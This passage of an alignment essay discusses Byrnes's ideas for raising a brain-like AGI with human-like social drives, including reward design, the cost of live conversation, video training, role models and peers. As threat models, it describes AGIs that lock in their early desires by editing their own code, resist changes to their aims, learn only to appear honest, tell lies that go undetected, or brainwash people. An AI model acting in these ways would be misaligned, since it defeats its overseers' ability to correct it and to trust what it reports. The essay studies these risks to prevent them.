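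Experiments with invented documents about well-behaved AIs showed that the choice of training text can change a language model's behaviour a great deal. But a brain-like AGI learns what to want from reward, and living with a family gives it no reward until somebody has specified which events are rewarding. Byrnes's objection therefore seems decisive for such a system.

### Childhood and the rest of life

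Byrnes thinks that a loving human family would probably work for an AGI that already had suitable drives, but he doubts that it is necessary, practical or the best choice. In January 2026 he revised his account to stress that childhood is only part of the training environment. Programmers are used to choosing everything a learning system experiences, but a brain-like AGI would keep learning after its release, from experiences they could not choose. He therefore suggests, as a first approximation, that childhood can mostly be ignored.

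The approximation fails if the AGI does something irreversible before the world has had time to change it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bad start gives an AGI a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking a disastrous step on its first day of freedom, and that this daily chance halves every 100 days as it learns better. Eventually its childhood no longer affects its character, but the chance that it has taken the disastrous step by then is about 13 per cent. Running the AGI faster would not help, because it would both learn and act sooner.

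An AGI might also edit its own code to make its early desires permanent. On this view, an upbringing would have to produce an AGI that avoids irreversible steps and does not try to stop its own development, even if its character is still unfinished.

### What would live company cost?

Byrnes's practical objection to a human family is that people are slow. A computer chip can switch every half a nanosecond, while he estimates that most operations in neurons are accurate to about 5 milliseconds, which is ten million times longer. Engineers might be 10,000 times worse than the brain at dividing the work among many parts. An AGI could then still think 1,000 times as fast as a person, and would get through 20 years of experience in

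20 years ÷ 1,000 = 7.3 days

Now suppose its upbringing includes 5,000 hours of live conversation, or about 40 minutes a day over 20 years. The people in those conversations cannot speed up, so this part takes

5,000 hours ÷ 24 = 208 days

That is nearly seven months, even if people take turns around the clock. Conversation would make up about 3 per cent of the AGI's experience but take 97 per cent of the training time. Designers would also probably need several attempts. Ten attempts would take almost six years with conversation and about ten weeks without it. A company that believed, rightly or wrongly, that conversation was unnecessary would therefore be far ahead.

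This depends on the AGI's speed, which Byrnes says could be much lower or even higher. At only ten times human speed, 20 years of experience would take two years, and adding seven months of conversation would be tolerable.

To save time, several copies of the AGI could talk to different people at once and then merge what they have learned.

| How the AGI gets 5,000 hours of conversation | Other experience | Live conversation | Total |
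|---|---|---|---|
| It gets none | 7 days | 0 days | 7 days |
| One copy has all of it | 7 days | 208 days | 215 days |
| Ten copies share it | 7 days | 21 days | 28 days |
| 100 copies share it | 7 days | 2 days | 9 days |

Byrnes guesses that ten parallel conversations would teach almost as much as ten in a row, especially if they covered different topics. That is plausible for facts but less so for relationships. A person can hold a real conversation with only one copy at a time, so 100 copies would need 100 people, and the merged AGI would have spent 50 hours with each. The children in St. Petersburg's Baby Homes had about 100 caregivers in two years, and their social development improved when they had fewer, more consistent caregivers. An AGI might not share this need if its designers left out attachment to particular people. Byrnes sees no use in AGI alignment for separate drives such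 as love and loneliness.

Speed would also distort each conversation. At 1,000 times human speed, a one-second silence would seem nearly 17 minutes long to the AGI. If it learned from quick replies, as babies do, its designers would have to pause it while the other person was thinking.

### Could it learn from labelled video?

Byrnes also suggests saving time with video, which designers can play at any speed. They could label it too, for example by rewarding the AGI whenever it attended to a happy character, or by marking which characters deserved admiration. He admits that he gives more weight than most people to learning by watching. He considers it active because viewers can choose what to attend to, guess what will happen next, and later practise what they saw.

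The evidence is mixed on whether children need live interaction to learn. Many learn largely by watching, but babies picked up Mandarin sounds from live speakers and not from recordings. An AGI might not have this limitation, since language models learn an enormous amount from static text.

A more serious difficulty is that video could give an AGI Sympathy Reward but not Approval Reward, as Byrnes accepts in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026). Characters on the screen can be visibly happy, so the AGI would have many occasions to want people to feel good. But nobody on the screen is thinking about the AGI, so it would have no occasion to want people to think well of it.

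Byrnes considers that combination dangerous. Sympathy Reward alone could lead a powerful AGI to maximise pleasure, perhaps by strapping everyone to tables and giving them heroin. In people, he thinks, Approval Reward counteracts this by making them respect others' wishes and take pride in following norms. He therefore wants the AGI to have some live conversations, in which someone gives it a problem, it finds the answer, and the person is pleased. Nobody knows how many hours this would take. Video could reduce the number, but a design that relies on Approval Reward would still need some live conversation.

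### Signals that set off the inborn detectors

Ordinary software can already recognise faces and speech, and its output could signal to the AGI's reward function that a person is present. A designer would therefore not have to reproduce a nursery to trigger the inborn detectors. This looks like the easiest of the human requirements to replace.

Getting the AGI to care about the right beings is harder. It might be as indifferent to some people as most of us are to bacteria if its reactions failed to cover them, or spend resources on the comfort of teddy bears if its reactions covered too much. Even in humans, detectors alone do not determine which beings a person cares about. Someone who regards bees as little machines may begin to care about them when his friends do. According to *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, people also decide whether to empathise with someone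 or shut them out partly based on which feels better.

An AGI with a perfect face detector could also learn to ignore people who are suffering, because doing so would spare it an unpleasant reaction. Designers could stop it from learning to override the detector, but then it might never extend its concern to people the detector misses, such as those who contact it only in writing.

An upbringing on video would make this worse. Children see both people and pictures, and they learn that pictures have no feelings. Byrnes speculates that realistic images seemed alive to adults in the ancient Near East, who fed and dressed their statues, and that this changed gradually between about 1300 and 800 BC. An AGI that had seen people only on screens would have no real company to compare them with. It might care about fictional characters as if they were real, or treat real people as fictional.

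Byrnes would tune the detectors to people and not animals, because he expects that an AGI that cared about people would treat animals well to the extent that people wanted. He thinks people mostly want this when it requires no sacrifice. Animals would then have little protection when treating them well required one.

### People whose feelings are real and visible

To sympathise with people, an AGI has to learn what their expressions and words reveal about how they feel. Recordings could teach it much of this, but actors in films often cry without being sad, and many people who post videos of themselves are performing too. Labelling the recordings would help only if the labellers knew what the person on the screen had felt. Designers could instead record volunteers who reported their feelings at the time. Language models acting as parents would be poor substitutes for people, because nobody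 knows whether they feel anything when they produce affectionate words.

The AGI also needs an internal representation of feelings that its reward function can detect. Byrnes considers three ways to provide one. Designers could give the AGI human-like emotions, so that it uses its own feelings to interpret other people's, as in his sketch of the human circuit. They could let it watch people until it formed a concept of distress, then find that concept inside the system and attach a reward to it. Or they could write the concepts by hand, which he suspects makes little sense, because a concept of distress is useful only through its many connections with sights, sounds and situations, and the system has to learn those.

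Byrnes leans towards locating the AGI's learned concepts and attaching the reward to them. The AGI might then not need to have suffered itself, so its upbringing could leave out pain. But its concepts would change as it learned more, and the reward might end up attached to something else.

Designers would like to leave out spite, and in Byrnes's circuit they could do so by making the AGI classify everyone as a friend. He isn't worried that such an AGI would fail to stand up to bullies, because sympathy for the victims would give it enough reason to do so. But if it understood others through its own emotions, it might misread spiteful people without feeling spite itself, so Byrnes thinks it may need a very small amount of spite, or spite only during training.

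### Admired models

People tend to imitate those they admire and to adopt their values. Parents have little say in whom a teenager admires, but an AGI's designers could choose whom it admires. Software could recognise the chosen people on video, and the designers could directly increase the AGI's admiration for them. The AGI would also pick up its role models' faults, and somebody would have to decide who deserved to be a role model.

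Even a good role model can teach an AGI the wrong lesson. Suppose the AGI wants the approval of an engineer called Hugh, who values honesty. Hugh approves whenever the AGI seems honest, whether or not it is, so the AGI may learn only to seem honest. *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals* discusses a similar problem in children. A child whose parents punish him for stealing learns some mixture of "don't steal" and "don't get caught stealing".

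Byrnes would rather edit the drives so that less depends on whom the AGI admires. He gives the example of Bob, who is proud of his knowledge of wine. Bob may have taken up wine because his friends admire people who know about it. Or he may love wine, come to admire others who love it, and feel proud of being like them. Similarly, an AGI with an inborn dislike of confusion might come to admire people who explain things well and take pride in being honest and clear. Its upbringing would then need puzzles and people who enjoy explaining them more than it would need any particular mentor.

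Byrnes admits this is a convoluted way to produce honesty, and he is unsure of parts of the mechanism. An AGI that disliked confusion would still need real listeners whose opinion mattered to it, because it could avoid confusion by understanding everything and telling nobody.

### Companions of similar power

Children grow up among people who can catch them lying and make them ashamed of it, but a very powerful AGI might be able to avoid being caught. In his 2026 notes, Byrnes argues both for and against the idea that decency depends on some chance of being caught.

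In the pessimistic argument, he observes that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligent system could find lies that nobody would ever detect, so it might never imagine being caught. If it wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into admiring it. Approval Reward might then produce cooperation only among people of roughly equal power.

Against this, Byrnes notices that he worries about being caught even in lies the other person would not mind. Yet he hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing with them in public, as long as he is confident he is right. He seems to be protecting his picture of himself as an honest person. People also try to live up to imagined judges, such as a cartoon character, whom they have no reason to brainwash.

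Byrnes mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who he thinks stayed fairly sane and humble while holding great power in Singapore for 30 years. One favourable example proves little, and Byrnes concedes that Lee's power was not absolute. One unusually scrupulous man's introspection is also weak evidence about people in general. Byrnes concludes that some virtuous motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the system is set up correctly.

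Designers could give an AGI peers of similar power by raising several AGIs together. These peers would be better than people at detecting each other's lies. But an AGI might learn from them to be fair only to those who can retaliate, and the group might come to see people as outsiders. Each AGI would therefore also need to deal with people who depended on it and could not check what it did, much as older children look after younger ones.

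Designers would find it hard to give an AGI real impunity, because they would want to watch it and a clever AGI would suspect that they were watching. Sympathy Reward has the advantage that it can work when nobody is watching, because it depends on what the AGI believes about the other person's feelings. Approval Reward can do so only if the AGI has learned to imagine someone judging it.

Designers might also be able to edit the drive. If people need occasional real reminders to stay decent, some setting in the brain might determine how often, and designers could change it. The pessimist in Byrnes's argument doubts this, because reactions may stop fitting the world if real feedback never corrects them. Nobody has identified such a setting, so companions of similar power are probably the hardest requirement to do without.

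### The order of stages

Human social drives are at work from infancy, when a child knows almost nothing about people. Designers could instead let the AGI learn about people from recordings first, and turn on its social rewards only once it had a good concept of a person. It would then be less likely to attach itself to the wrong thing, as a chick does when it attaches itself to a box.

But the AGI would have to want something in the meantime, or it would have no reason to explore. The longer it pursued other aims, the better it could resist changes to them. Byrnes plans for a scenario in which someone has already built a powerful AGI that pursues its reward with no concern for people. Turning on the social drives early would avoid this danger, but the drives would then have to work with the system's first, crude concepts.

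Designers could find out which order works best by raising identical copies of a young AGI in different ways, which researchers cannot do with children. They could vary the age at which company begins separately from the length of time without it, and so answer the question that the orphanage studies left open. But if the AGI can suffer, depriving copies of company would raise the same ethical objection as Harlow's isolation chambers. Byrnes expects brain-like AGIs to be conscious even if their designers try to prevent it.

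### Company in adulthood

People can deteriorate without company, and an AGI that runs much faster than a human brain could experience very long periods without it. At 1,000 times human speed, working alone for eight hours overnight would give it 11 months of experience, and a 60-hour weekend alone would give it almost seven years.

Designers could slow the AGI down so that it was never alone for long, but they would lose most of the benefit of its speed. They could give it other AIs for company. These would also think fast, though, and in a week a group of them could develop 20 years' worth of customs without any human taking part.

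The easiest solution may be to edit the drive so that the AGI's social reactions stop changing while it is alone. Human social reactions may already work this way, according to Byrnes's account of the predictors. However, the AGI would still develop new ideas while alone, and its unchanged reactions might fit those ideas badly.

Company can also harm an AGI. After its release, it would meet people who flattered it, lied to it or tried to use it against others, and its designers could not choose these people as they had chosen its first companions. Byrnes expects competition to push firms to replace generous AGIs with selfish and ruthless ones. Whoever ran the AGI would therefore have to keep providing good company long after the designers had finished, even when this put them at a competitive disadvantage.

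### Why designers cannot rely on how people turn out

Even if an AGI resembled people in every respect, its designers could argue only that it would probably turn out well, because most people do. Suppose 95 people in 100 can be trusted with a great deal of power. A society can cope with the other five because they are outnumbered. But if a company made a million copies of one AGI, there would be a 5 per cent chance that none of them could be trusted.

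In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith asks how closely an AI must resemble humans to be safe. An argument for safety based on how people turn out requires a close resemblance, which a real AGI would lack. It would have no human childhood and only a partial copy of the social circuits. Byrnes thinks designers might realistically hope to understand the 20 per cent of the circuitry that accounts for 80 per cent of human social behaviour. Designers might also give the AGI ten times as many simulated neurons as a human brain has.

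Nobody knows what greater intelligence would do to an AGI's motives. Byrnes contrasts two brilliant people, the mathematician Emmy Noether, who was a good person as far as he can tell, and the physicist William Shockley, who in his view was not. Even a reliable correlation between intelligence and morality in people might not hold far beyond the human range.

Imprinting very reliably leads chicks in nature to follow hens, but changing one condition can lead a laboratory chick to follow a rotating box instead. Someone who understood how imprinting works could have predicted this, even though it breaks the pattern seen in nature. An AGI's designers would need to understand how every drive they installed works, so that they could predict its effects when conditions change.

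Ali Minai's *Position Paper* (2025) argues that expectations about AGI safety should draw much more on what we know of animals and humans. For an AGI outside the human range, the most useful part of that knowledge would be how the circuits behind social drives work. We would need to know what triggers each circuit, including things no human has ever encountered, and how learning attaches the circuit to new concepts. We would also need to predict how much a given experience strengthens or weakens the resulting motive, and how an AGI's greater speed or power would change that effect.

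Byrnes plans to start with differences in personality. He thinks people differ partly because their inborn drives vary in strength, so comparing people might show how a change in one drive affects adult character. These comparisons would reveal less about unusual upbringings, for which the orphanages and Harlow's monkeys remain the closest evidence. Designers could also examine the AGI's internal workings and test it in a closed environment, but Byrnes doubts this would be enough without an explanation of how its motives formed.

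Researchers could test an account of how upbringing shapes an AGI's motives by predicting how copies of a weak AGI with different childhoods would behave, then raising them to find out. If the researchers could not predict which copies would lie when the copies believed nobody could catch them, they would have no basis for trusting the account about a stronger system. Correct predictions would be encouraging, but experiments on weak systems cannot show how great power would affect the same motives.
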